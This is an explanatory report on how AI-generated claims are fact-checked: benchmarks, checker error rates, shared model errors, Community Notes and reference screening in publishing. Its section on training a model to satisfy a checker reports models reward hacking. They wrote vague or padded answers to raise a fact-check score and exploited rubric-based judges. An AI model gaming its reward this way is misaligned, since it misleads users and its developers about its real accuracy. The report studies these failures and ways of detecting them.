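| Word statistics, no evidence | 55 | 43 | 60 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no evidence | 64 | 47 | 54 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with search | 71 | 47 | 35 | 44 |
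| AIC CTU | 61 | 57 | 40 | 45 |
| SANCTUARY | 71 | 70 | 37 | 45 |

On ClimateCheck, searching for evidence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 19 percentage points. The search often returned abstracts irrelevant to the claim, because the technical terms in abstracts differ from the everyday language in posts. Both prize-winning systems did much worse than the program that read no evidence. That program benefited because the wording of the posts gives away many of the verdicts, a flaw similar to FEVER's.

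When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the search results with evidence selected by people, the accuracy of two Llama models rose by 14 to 22 points. They conclude that search is the main bottleneck, but it is probably not the only one. A gain of 15 points would take Llama 3.1 70B to about 50% on ClimateCheck, still below its score without any evidence.

The competition's rules also limited the prize-winners. They had to use open models on a single modest graphics processor and take at most a minute per claim. But a commercial frontier model in the same study also did worse with search results than without them, so bad evidence is not a problem only for small models.

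Stronger models benefit greatly from good evidence. DeVerna and Yan (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already judged. Web search helped only moderately, although PolitiFact's articles were online. Giving the models summaries of those articles more than tripled the average score. This is a good way to recognise a false claim that is circulating again, but a new claim has no such article, so the result does not show that the models can check new claims on their own.

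### Checking long research reports

Claims in a deep research report are harder to check because the evidence may be spread over several papers. SAFE makes a fixed series of searches, but newer checkers are often agents that decide whether to search for more evidence. At each step, one of them, FIRE, gives a verdict if its confidence is high enough and otherwise writes another query.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more thorough agent called DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report to work out what a sentence means, then plans several searches and summarises the documents it finds. Because a summary may omit a figure or condition that the claim depends on, the agent then goes back to each document with detailed follow-up questions. If it still lacks enough evidence, it searches again.

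The test used 621 sentences from research reports, whose labels experts had revised over several rounds. A sentence counted as unsupported if any part of it was false or unproven. All the checkers below used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The figures for errors caught and false alarms are approximate because they come from converting the published scores into this report's measures.

| Checker | Accuracy | Recall (errors caught) | False-positive rate | Cost per claim |
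|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 56% | 80% | 59% | negligible |
| FIRE | 59% | 59% | 42% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69% | 22% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, up to ten related claims together | 76% | 56% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83% | 76% | 12% | $1.16 |

About 61% of the sentences were supported, so a program that accepted everything would have scored higher than SAFE or FIRE. SAFE usually rejects a claim when no search extract confirms it, so it catches most errors but also rejects more than half of the correct sentences. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, accepts a claim if it finds documents on the same subject, and therefore misses nearly four in five errors.

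DeepFact-Eval is the only one that does reasonably well on both measures. With GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.1, its accuracy rose to 87%. But it costs $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims together reduces the total to $42, but the share of errors caught drops from about three-quarters to just over half.

People also find this work difficult. The team gave specialists with doctoral-level training a set of sentences to check and hid 143 with known answers among them. It had planted errors in 120 of the 143. Without an AI checker, the specialists judged only 87 of the 143 correctly, so they missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors. After three rounds of reviewing AI checkers' verdicts and reasons, they judged 130 correctly. Not all of the gain comes from having AI help, because the checkers improved from round to round and the specialists became familiar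 with the material.

### Newsrooms and Community Notes

Professional fact-checkers need to know which new claims are spreading and where the evidence is, and they must explain their conclusions to readers, so a verdict alone is rarely what they need. In *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) examined 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking and found that 56% were vague about how anyone would use the technology. Of the papers that aimed to replace human fact-checkers, 81% relied on software that assigns labels, and only 31% included a search for evidence. The study's examples of vagueness include the paper on FEVER, which Vlachos helped create.

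The largest deployment described in this section's sources is on X, formerly Twitter. In its Community Notes programme, users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. AI programs have also been able to propose notes since September 2025.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one such program for three months. It searched the web and X, decided whether the evidence justified a note, wrote the note and filtered out weak drafts. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning users rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, but right-leaning users rated them only about 0.01 higher.

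13% of the AI notes reached public display, compared with 18% of the human notes. Timing may explain this, because X let AI programs see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and later notes receive fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher on average, but the difference in how many would have qualified for display on those ratings was not statistically significant.

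AI now writes about half of the Community Notes that the public sees on X. X's own program, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes rated helpful in June 2026, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Two versions of the Grok model each draft up to three notes per post. Other software picks the best draft from each version, rejects those that seem weak or poorly sourced, and later deletes notes that attract bad ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones.

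Before an AI program may publish notes for rating, X tests 50 of its drafts. At least 95% of the links must work, at least 98% of the notes must be free of abuse, and a classifier must predict that enough of them address the claims in the posts without adding opinion. A note whose source doesn't support it could pass all three tests, so the human raters have to catch that error.

Ratings measure whether people find a note helpful, not whether it is true. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, cite a study by Allen and colleagues in which 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That study predates the AI writers, and neither of the two evaluations of AI notes directly measured the notes' accuracy.

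### Checking without evidence

Searching takes time and money, and sometimes there is nothing to find. A cheaper approach uses the fact that a model with a gap in its knowledge often fills it differently on each run. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* turns this into a measure. The method has the model answer a question several times, usually ten, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

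semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

This is the simpler version, for models whose probabilities are not available. The full version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it.

Suppose a model answers ten times which building took the height record from the Eiffel Tower.

| Answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Chrysler Building | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
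| 5 Chrysler Building, 4 Empire State Building, 1 Woolworth Building | 0.35 + 0.37 + 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 10 Empire State Building | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |

The second row is a warning that the model may be guessing. To check a whole paragraph, the method splits the text into claims and has a model write questions that each claim would answer. It then measures how much new answers to those questions vary.

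Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.79 (chance is 0.5). Measuring variation in wording instead of meaning gave 0.69. The software can group answers incorrectly, however. It raised a false alarm on one question about a launch date because it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers.

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of entropy. All ten answers are wrong, but they agree, so the entropy is as low as it would be for ten correct answers. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that entropy compares an answer only with the model's other answers, not with the facts.

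Errors that a model repeats every time may be common in current chatbots. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five open models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. After the training, the models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%. When the researchers asked for ten new answers to each of these questions, 68% of the errors came back unchanged. The AUC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 before the training to 0.51 after it, close to chance.

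The original study also used models trained to follow instructions, and still found an AUC of about 0.79, so this training cannot be the whole explanation. The later study used newer models and a sampling setting that favours the most likely words, which makes repeated answers more alike. Semantic entropy may therefore work well on one model and fail on another, so anyone who relies on it should first test it on the model in question.

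Semantic entropy also works less well within long texts. A model that has just invented a university for someone may go on to invent a degree and a supervisor that fit. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a series. These follow-on errors were almost four times as common as first errors. The experiment covered only four small models, but it suggests that when one claim in a paragraph looks doubtful, a person should check the sentences after it too.

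### Claims that the pipeline cannot settle

Some claims have no page that could confirm or refute them. Nobody can yet verify that the number of tourists in Paris will double by 2040. A checker can verify only that a particular institute made this forecast, and perhaps how accurate its earlier forecasts were.

Causal claims are easy to mishandle because their parts are often true. A checker may split "The new speed limit cut road deaths by 10%" into two claims, that the limit changed and that deaths fell by 10%. Good evidence for both doesn't show that the limit caused the fall, since safer cars or less traffic could explain it. The checker also needs a study that estimates what would have happened without the new limit, for example by comparing the affected roads with similar ones where the limit stayed the same.

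Judgements can go unnoticed in the same way. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of checkable facts, yet five of the 30 unsupported claims they examined were subjective. One was a journalist's praise for an actor, which Perplexity copied from a quotation on Wikipedia and presented as fact. A checker can establish who expressed an opinion, but not whether it is right.

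Other disputes arise because sources define a term differently. Paris has about two million inhabitants within the city limits and more than ten million with its suburbs, so a checker could find reliable sources for and against either figure. The checker should state which definition each source uses instead of treating one figure as correct.

Sometimes the evidence for a claim exists only as raw data. To check whether hospital stays in a region became shorter, a program may have to combine several tables with millions of rows, too many for any model to read directly. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 80 such databases. More than half of the 30 models tested scored below 55%, and the models often failed to recognise when there was not enough data to judge a claim.

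Even simple facts are hard to check when the event is very recent. Ten minutes after an explosion, a search may find nothing about either a true report or a false one, so the only sound verdict is "not enough evidence". A checker that treats a lack of results as refutation will reject true news, and one that accepts the first matching page may be relying on a copy of the rumour. The Community Writer partly addresses this by checking again later. If it first examined a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can make a second attempt 45 minutes later, when users may have added suggestions. It also reconsiders its own notes after one hour and three hours if they have not yet been rated "helpful".

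## Measuring the checker's own errors

Suppose a checker flags 15% of the claims in a large set of AI-written reports. The real share of false claims could be lower than 15%, because some flags are false alarms, or higher, because the checker misses some errors. To find out, someone has to check a sample of the claims by hand and compare the results with the checker's.

### From flags to an error rate

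The hand-checked sample gives the checker's recall and its false-positive rate. Subtracting the false-positive rate from 1 gives the specificity, the share of true claims that the checker passes. If b is the real share of false claims, r the recall and s the specificity, then

flagged share = rb + (1 − s)(1 − b)

Solving for b gives

b = (flagged share + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

If a checker flags 15% of claims and has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the share of claims that are false, b, is 0.10/0.85, or 11.8%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 118 are false and 882 are true. The checker flags 106 of the false claims and 44 of the true ones, which is 150 in total, or 15%.

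Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it for screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that grade answers and show how to calculate the margin of error. By their formula, a random sample of 200 hand-checked claims would give an estimate of 11.8%, plus or minus about 3.7 percentage points, however many claims the checker reads. The 200 labels alone would give a margin of about 4.5 points, so the checker improves the estimate only slightly. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, paid $7.50 per claim for hand-checking. At that rate, the sample would cost $1,500.

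Reusing the checker's measured recall and specificity on a new batch of text avoids the need for new labels, but it can give wrong error rates if either measure has changed. Suppose 10% of model A's claims are false and the checker catches 90% of them, while 12% of model B's claims are false but the errors are subtler, so the checker catches only 60%. With a specificity of 0.95 for both, the checker flags 13.5% of A's claims and 11.6% of B's. Using A's recall for both models gives estimated error rates of 10% for A and 7.8% for B, which wrongly makes B appear more accurate.

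*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. Youden's J, defined as r + s − 1, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags at random. When the model Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model before comparing the models.

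A low J also magnifies small mistakes in measuring the checker's error rates, because the formula divides by J. On research reports, SAFE's recall of 80% and false-positive rate of 59% give a J of only 0.21. If 10% of claims are false, misjudging SAFE's false-positive rate by one point shifts the estimated error rate by more than four points, compared with about one point for the checker in the first example.

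*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers to estimate how often different reviewers made similar points. In a hand-labelled set, the AI judge had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. That set contained no pairs in which both comments came from human reviewers, so the correction depended on the assumption that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs.

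Recall is hard to measure when errors are rare. If 2% of claims are false, a random sample of 200 contains about four false ones, and a checker that catches all four could still have a true recall as low as 47%. Researchers often plant errors to get around this, but planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

### Sampling without a checker

Someone who only wants to know whether a body of text is accurate enough can check a random sample of its claims without using the checker. If 300 randomly chosen claims are all true, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If 1% of the claims were false, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). For other sample sizes with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims, so a sample of 30 rules out only error rates above about 10%. One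 error among 300 claims raises the limit from 1% to 1.6%.

The sample has to be random. Checking only the first page of each report would miss the errors that become more frequent towards the end of a text, as they did in ChatGPT's biographies. Errors also cluster within reports, so checking 300 claims from ten reports provides much less information than checking one claim from each of 300 reports.

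Human reviewers must also notice the errors, and even the specialists in the DeepFact study often missed errors. If reviewers miss 40% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%.

The overall error rate can be low even if the rate is high among a small group of claims where mistakes are dangerous. If one claim in twenty is a drug dose, the 300 sampled claims include only about 15 doses. Even if no errors are found in those 15, the error rate for doses could be as high as 18%. A hospital should therefore sample doses separately. It should also draw a new sample whenever the developer updates the model.

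### When people disagree about the label

Niwa and colleagues built a test from 85 questions about misleading claims that had circulated on Japanese social media. They split the answers of eleven models into 1,913 claims and had three professional annotators judge each one. The answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, so they dated every label. Otherwise, a checker could lose marks because the facts had changed since the annotators judged the claim.

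The test also shows why an average accuracy figure is not enough to judge a checker. Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and all six models tested as checkers were less accurate on those than on the supplementary claims.

Two further annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94%. They had an easier task than the original annotators because they received the passage that had settled each claim. Fact-checkers who judge social media posts agree much less often. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that three hired professionals rated 188 posts and agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok-3 agreed with them 57.9% of the time, which makes it almost as good as another fact-checker by that measure. However, ratings with so little agreement are a poor standard for measuring a checker's errors.

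Labellers sometimes disagree about where "partly true" begins. Wack and Warren had two people label 100 of Grok's replies as true, false, mixed or declined. The two labellers agreed on 84% of all the replies, and on 99% of those that each had labelled either true or false. Anyone labelling a sample should decide beforehand how to treat half-truths.

Wrong labels can make a good checker look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and the person labelling them mislabels 5% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. That person marks 95 false claims and 45 true ones as false, 140 in all. A perfect checker flags all 100 false claims, but only 95 of them are among the 140, so its measured recall is 68%. Rechecking claims on which the labels and the checker disagree, as Wei and colleagues did for SAFE, corrects most of this error.

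### Errors that models share

Many systems use one language model to check another. Suppose the writing model makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. If the checker misses 10% of false claims and its errors are independent of the writing model's, 10 false claims remain, or 1% of all claims. If the checker shares half of the writing model's errors, it passes those 50 and misses 10% of the other 50, so 55 remain, or 5.5%.

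Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for two models that judge the same false claims. If the first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of them, the second a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, the share that both accept is 0.5% if their errors are independent and 2.5% if the correlation between their errors is 0.3. The share is highest, at 5%, when the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

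Pairing models from different companies did little to prevent shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using probes that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than their origin. When the team used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Half of the claims in that calculation were false, so the figure would be much lower for ordinary text.

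One test for shared errors needs no labels. A researcher asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, because the two statements can't both be true. The test misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

Earlier work had found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, because when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. In *Do Large Language Models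 Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Voting among models helps less when the models make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge pairs of sentences. In two of the three tests, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, which is similar to checking a claim against a source.

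| Test | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI), 9 models | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI), 9 models | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the better explanation (AlphaNLI), 9 models | 91.2% | 88.7% |

The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because nobody knows in advance which model will be best. On MNLI, the vote beat the average model by more than four points. But k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ are worth only k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. For Kohli's nine judges on MNLI, φ was 0.39, which gives 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right in only 90.9% of cases, whereas independent judges would almost never have been wrong. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" are defensible readings.

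AI judges also tend to favour their own answers, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls self-preference bias. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), several studies found a similar preference for models from the same family. A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so the more careful studies use tasks with verifiable answers or adjust for quality. Shared errors can produce the same effect without favouritism, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

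Outside evidence does more to prevent shared errors than a second model. For example, the systems in Zyskind's test caught most of their own overstatements when they checked their claims against the cited papers.

### True claims that look false

A checker that relies on memory is especially prone to errors about recent events. In August 2026, an AI news filter at Workloft, a small firm, picked up a report that Anthropic had released a standard for AI agents that operate laboratory equipment. Another AI agent dismissed the report as a probable hallucination. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) reports that opening Anthropic's announcement was enough to show that the release was real. An AI panel at the same firm had earlier rejected a genuine research finding because its dates were later than the models' training data. Telling the models the current date stopped such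 rejections.

These anecdotes come from one firm, but tests show the same weakness. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o judged 70% of older claims correctly but only 49% of those newer than its training data. The newer claims may also have been harder in other ways. GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern when it checked references from memory.

Wrongly rejecting true claims matters because people often ask about claims that are true. Wack and Warren collected posts on X that users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. In a sample of these verdicts, another AI system, from Perplexity, agreed with 84% of the "true" ones and 80% of the "false" ones. If about half of the questioned posts really are true, a checker that rejects every unusual claim would mislead users about as often as one that accepts every claim.

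### What verdicts do to readers

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by humans improved it by 18 percentage points. The 2,159 American participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT 3.5, which could not search the web, correctly labelled 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones. It labelled another 20% of the true headlines false and gave no definite verdict on the rest. When it labelled a true headline false, participants' belief in that headline fell by about 13 points.

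Newer checkers are far more accurate, but people still follow them when they are wrong. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans discuss headlines with chatbots that ran on GPT-5.1 and searched the web. The bots judged 80% to 91% of the headlines correctly, depending on the bot and the type of headline. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation.

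| Headline | Bot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline did about as much harm as a right verdict did good. The bots still helped overall, because they were right much more often than wrong. Their accuracy was probably higher than users can expect elsewhere, since the false headlines came from fact-checking sites and the bots had instructions to consult such sites. Left-leaning and right-leaning bots had similar influence.

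*@Grok Is This True?* also found that AI fact-checks change how accurate people's beliefs are, in an experiment with 1,592 Americans. On X, readers often have little besides the verdict to judge by, because only 30% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link.

Readers do not reliably catch what the checker misses. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), participants examined articles based on data, with an AI checker available. The checker judged 44 of 45 sound claims correctly, but only 12 of 29 misleading ones. The participants did little better on the misleading claims, judging 15 of 29 correctly.

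Practice with an AI checker may not improve people's own judgement. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged news items, discussed them with an AI system and then judged new items alone. Participants did better with the AI's help but gained no lasting skill. MIT News cites a press report of a 15% decline in the ability to detect fake news among people who relied on AI. The size of the decline is uncertain because there were only 67 participants.

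### Training a model to satisfy a checker

Developers can also use a checker in training. The model writes several answers, the checker scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This reduces only the errors that the checker can detect.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors per 1,000 claims, and the checker catches 90 of them. Training then removes nine-tenths of the detectable errors and none of the others, which leaves 9 detectable errors and 10 undetectable ones. The model's error rate has fallen from 10% to 1.9%, but the checker's recall has also fallen, from 90% to 47%. With a specificity of 95%, the checker now flags 5.8% of claims. Anyone who still uses a recall of 90% in the correction formula will estimate an error rate of 0.9%, half the true rate.

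A model can also raise its score in unwanted ways. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2025) used an automatic fact-checker, VeriScore, as a reward. A model rewarded only for the share of correct claims learned to write short, vague answers. Rewarding detail too led a model to add correct facts that didn't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

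Their solution combines three rewards. If an answer contains T claims, of which the checker confirms F, then

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards detail, though each additional fact adds less to the reward. The third penalises irrelevant facts by having another language model compare the answer with one from the original model. λ and μ set the weights. On six benchmarks, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and answers contained 23% more correct facts. Chen and colleagues trained the model with a faster version of VeriScore and measured these results with the original, so errors that both versions miss would not show up.

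An all-or-nothing reward is another option. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that such a reward cut hallucinations in long answers by 39.3% without making the model worse at mathematics, code or following instructions. A graded reward also improved accuracy but lowered quality. On short questions, the model learned to say "I don't know" more often when it didn't know the answer.

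Even an accurate checker can make a model worse if it checks the wrong things. For example, a checklist that rewards an answer for mentioning side effects does nothing to discourage false ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to satisfy checklists when answering medical questions. Three frontier models rated its answers above the original model's on 85.8% of the questions when they had the checklist, but rated the original's higher on 78.4% when they didn't. According to the paper, training had made the answers more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant.

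Such problems can be hard to notice because the score keeps rising. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built known biases into an AI judge so that they could tell when a model began to exploit them. Nobody knows an ordinary judge's biases in advance, so *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's answers twice every 20 training steps, once with the judge used in training and once with a stronger judge from another family. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the first judge's biases. But the gap does not reveal errors that both judges miss, and judges from different families miss many of the same errors. Finding those requires checking a fresh sample of the trained model's answers by hand.

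## Building checks into AI tools, publishing and the courts

A false claim can pass through an AI tool, an author, an editor and a publisher before it reaches a reader, and each of them could check it. The total cost depends on who does the checking. DeepFact-Eval, the most accurate of the checkers tested on research reports, costs about $232 to run on a report with 200 claims. If the report has 10,000 readers, a single check by the publisher costs 2.3 cents per reader, while separate checks by every reader would cost $2.3 million in total.

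| Stage | Possible check | Who does the work | Who faces a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Limit citations to sources the tool has retrieved | Tool developer | Nobody |
| Submission | Screen the references, then look up suspicious ones | Editors, conference chairs and moderators, many of them volunteers | Author |
| Court filing | Look up every cited case | The lawyer who signs, then the other side and the judge | The person who signs |
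| After publication | Report and correct errors | Readers and publishers | Author, sometimes |

None of the conference, journal and court rules below penalises the developer whose tool invented a reference. They all hold the author responsible.

### Inside the AI tool

The simplest safeguard is to let a model cite only pages it has opened. The software compares every link in the draft with a list of the pages the model opened, much as the academic search tools that Tay tested check their citations against database records. Even urlhealth, which tests only whether links work, removed most of the failed links from the stronger models' answers.

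Anthropic's Citations feature, which the company added to its programming interface in January 2025, also attaches the exact passage to each claim.

1. The developer supplies documents along with the question.
2. Software splits the documents into sentences, or into larger pieces if the developer prefers.
3. The model writes its answer and marks which pieces support each statement.
4. Software copies those pieces from the documents and returns them with their location, such as a page number.

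Because software copies the passage, the model cannot misquote it or point to one that does not exist. Anthropic reported at launch that the feature improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15% compared with most developers' own solutions. One customer, Endex, said invented sources and formatting faults fell from 10% to zero. Neither figure measures how often the passages support the statements. Equivalent features from OpenAI and Google in 2025 linked parts of an answer to web pages, so readers still had to find the passage themselves.

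An exact quotation can also mislead. For the invented magnesium trial, the feature could accurately quote the sentence about the 12 minutes and leave out the one about the placebo. Tay describes another failure, in which a model cites one retrieved paper for a claim it took from another. SemanticCite, a newer tool, therefore compares each claim with the full text of the cited paper and labels it supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. OpenScholar, which searches 45 million open-access papers, checks its draft answers against the passages it retrieved.

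*Science at LLM Speed* (2026), an essay on automated research, proposes judging whether a check is independent by asking what information it adds, what unfavourable answer it can return, and which claim that answer would rule out. For example, the links in a model's answer can be compared with a list of the pages it opened. The list adds information that the model did not write, and if a link is not on it, the model did not open that page. But this check cannot rule out the claim that the page supports the sentence citing it.

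Readers also need to know what a tool did not check. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines that had no warning. Marking verified headlines as well removed the effect. A tool that highlights only the problems it finds could similarly make readers more likely to believe sentences it never checked. It could instead label every sentence "passage found", "abstract only", "page blocked" or "no source". This would take little extra work, because the software already records which pages it fetched and whether it got the full text.

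### Screening at conferences

For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference ICLR required authors to disclose any use of language models and held them responsible for the output (ICLR, 2025). It received 19,525 valid submissions, and ICLR (2026) describes how it looked for invented references among them.

1. Software extracted the references and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web.
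2. Area chairs, who each oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, examined the flagged references.
3. The programme chairs, who run the selection, checked the flagged references again by hand.
4. They rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and gave authors a way to appeal.

At least three people examined each paper with a flagged reference. The chairs considered this necessary because the software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English.

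According to Naddaf and Quill, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations for ICLR and flagged 9,000. If each takes five minutes to look up, checking them all once takes 750 hours. The chairs would not say how many submissions they rejected for invented references, but ICLR rejected 779 for rule violations of all kinds, so the figure is at most 4% of submissions. The test of the checker CiteTracer used 807 references that had led to rejections at ICLR. If those were all the confirmed cases, only about one in eleven of GPTZero's flags was correct.

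ACL, the language-processing conference, ran its automated check much later, on the final versions of papers it had already accepted for 2026. ACL explains that the papers no longer had to be anonymous by then. Senior members of the programme committee reviewed the flagged citations, found more than 100 papers that cited non-existent works, and rejected them all. The association's executive later decided that the authors had to go through the normal resubmission process.

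By then, reviewers had already spent time on all those papers. Screening at submission, as ICLR did, avoids this waste, but then someone has to look up suspicious references in thousands of papers that the conference will reject anyway.

### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that arXiv would ban authors for one year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include hallucinated references, a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes, and a leftover note to fill in a table with real numbers. The Next Web calls the ban the first formal penalty by a major preprint platform for such papers.

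Dietterich wrote that after the ban, arXiv would accept an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue had accepted them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Authors can request reinstatement after the year-long ban, and arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work only in some cases, typically until the author has submitted three such papers.

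All co-authors who agreed to be listed share the responsibility. If the offending paper comes from a collaboration with thousands of members, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to find and punish the person who submitted it, though arXiv may also suspend that person.

arXiv uses a detection program to find suspect papers, and readers can report any that it misses. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Zhao and colleagues' estimate, from before the ban, that nearly four in five invented references got past the moderators supports that doubt.

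The volunteer moderators also have far more to read. Submissions have doubled in two years, and Gault (2026) reported in October that arXiv was limiting submissions because moderators could not keep up. Sigurðsson says that there are plenty of possible tools, but that testing and deploying them takes a lot of work and they soon become outdated as AI improves and authors adapt.

### Screening at journals

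The publisher Frontiers has built its own screening tool, which flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though not all of them are real. IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's tool, Veracity, on submissions to all the journals it owns. *Grounded AI Partners with Silverchair* (Hansen, 2026) announced that editors would also get Veracity's results inside ScholarOne, which journals use to receive manuscripts. Veracity will flag retracted papers, wrong details and sources that do not support the claims they are cited for. Checking whether sources support claims would extend routine screening, but the announcement gives no error rates.

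Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, described how her journals check references in 林's (2026) interview, *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*. Software screens new submissions for references it cannot find in databases, but it does not reliably catch the most realistic fakes, so editors investigate anything suspicious. If they find inappropriate hallucinated references, they reject the paper, even after accepting it. Where the problem is common, they may also contact the authors' institution.

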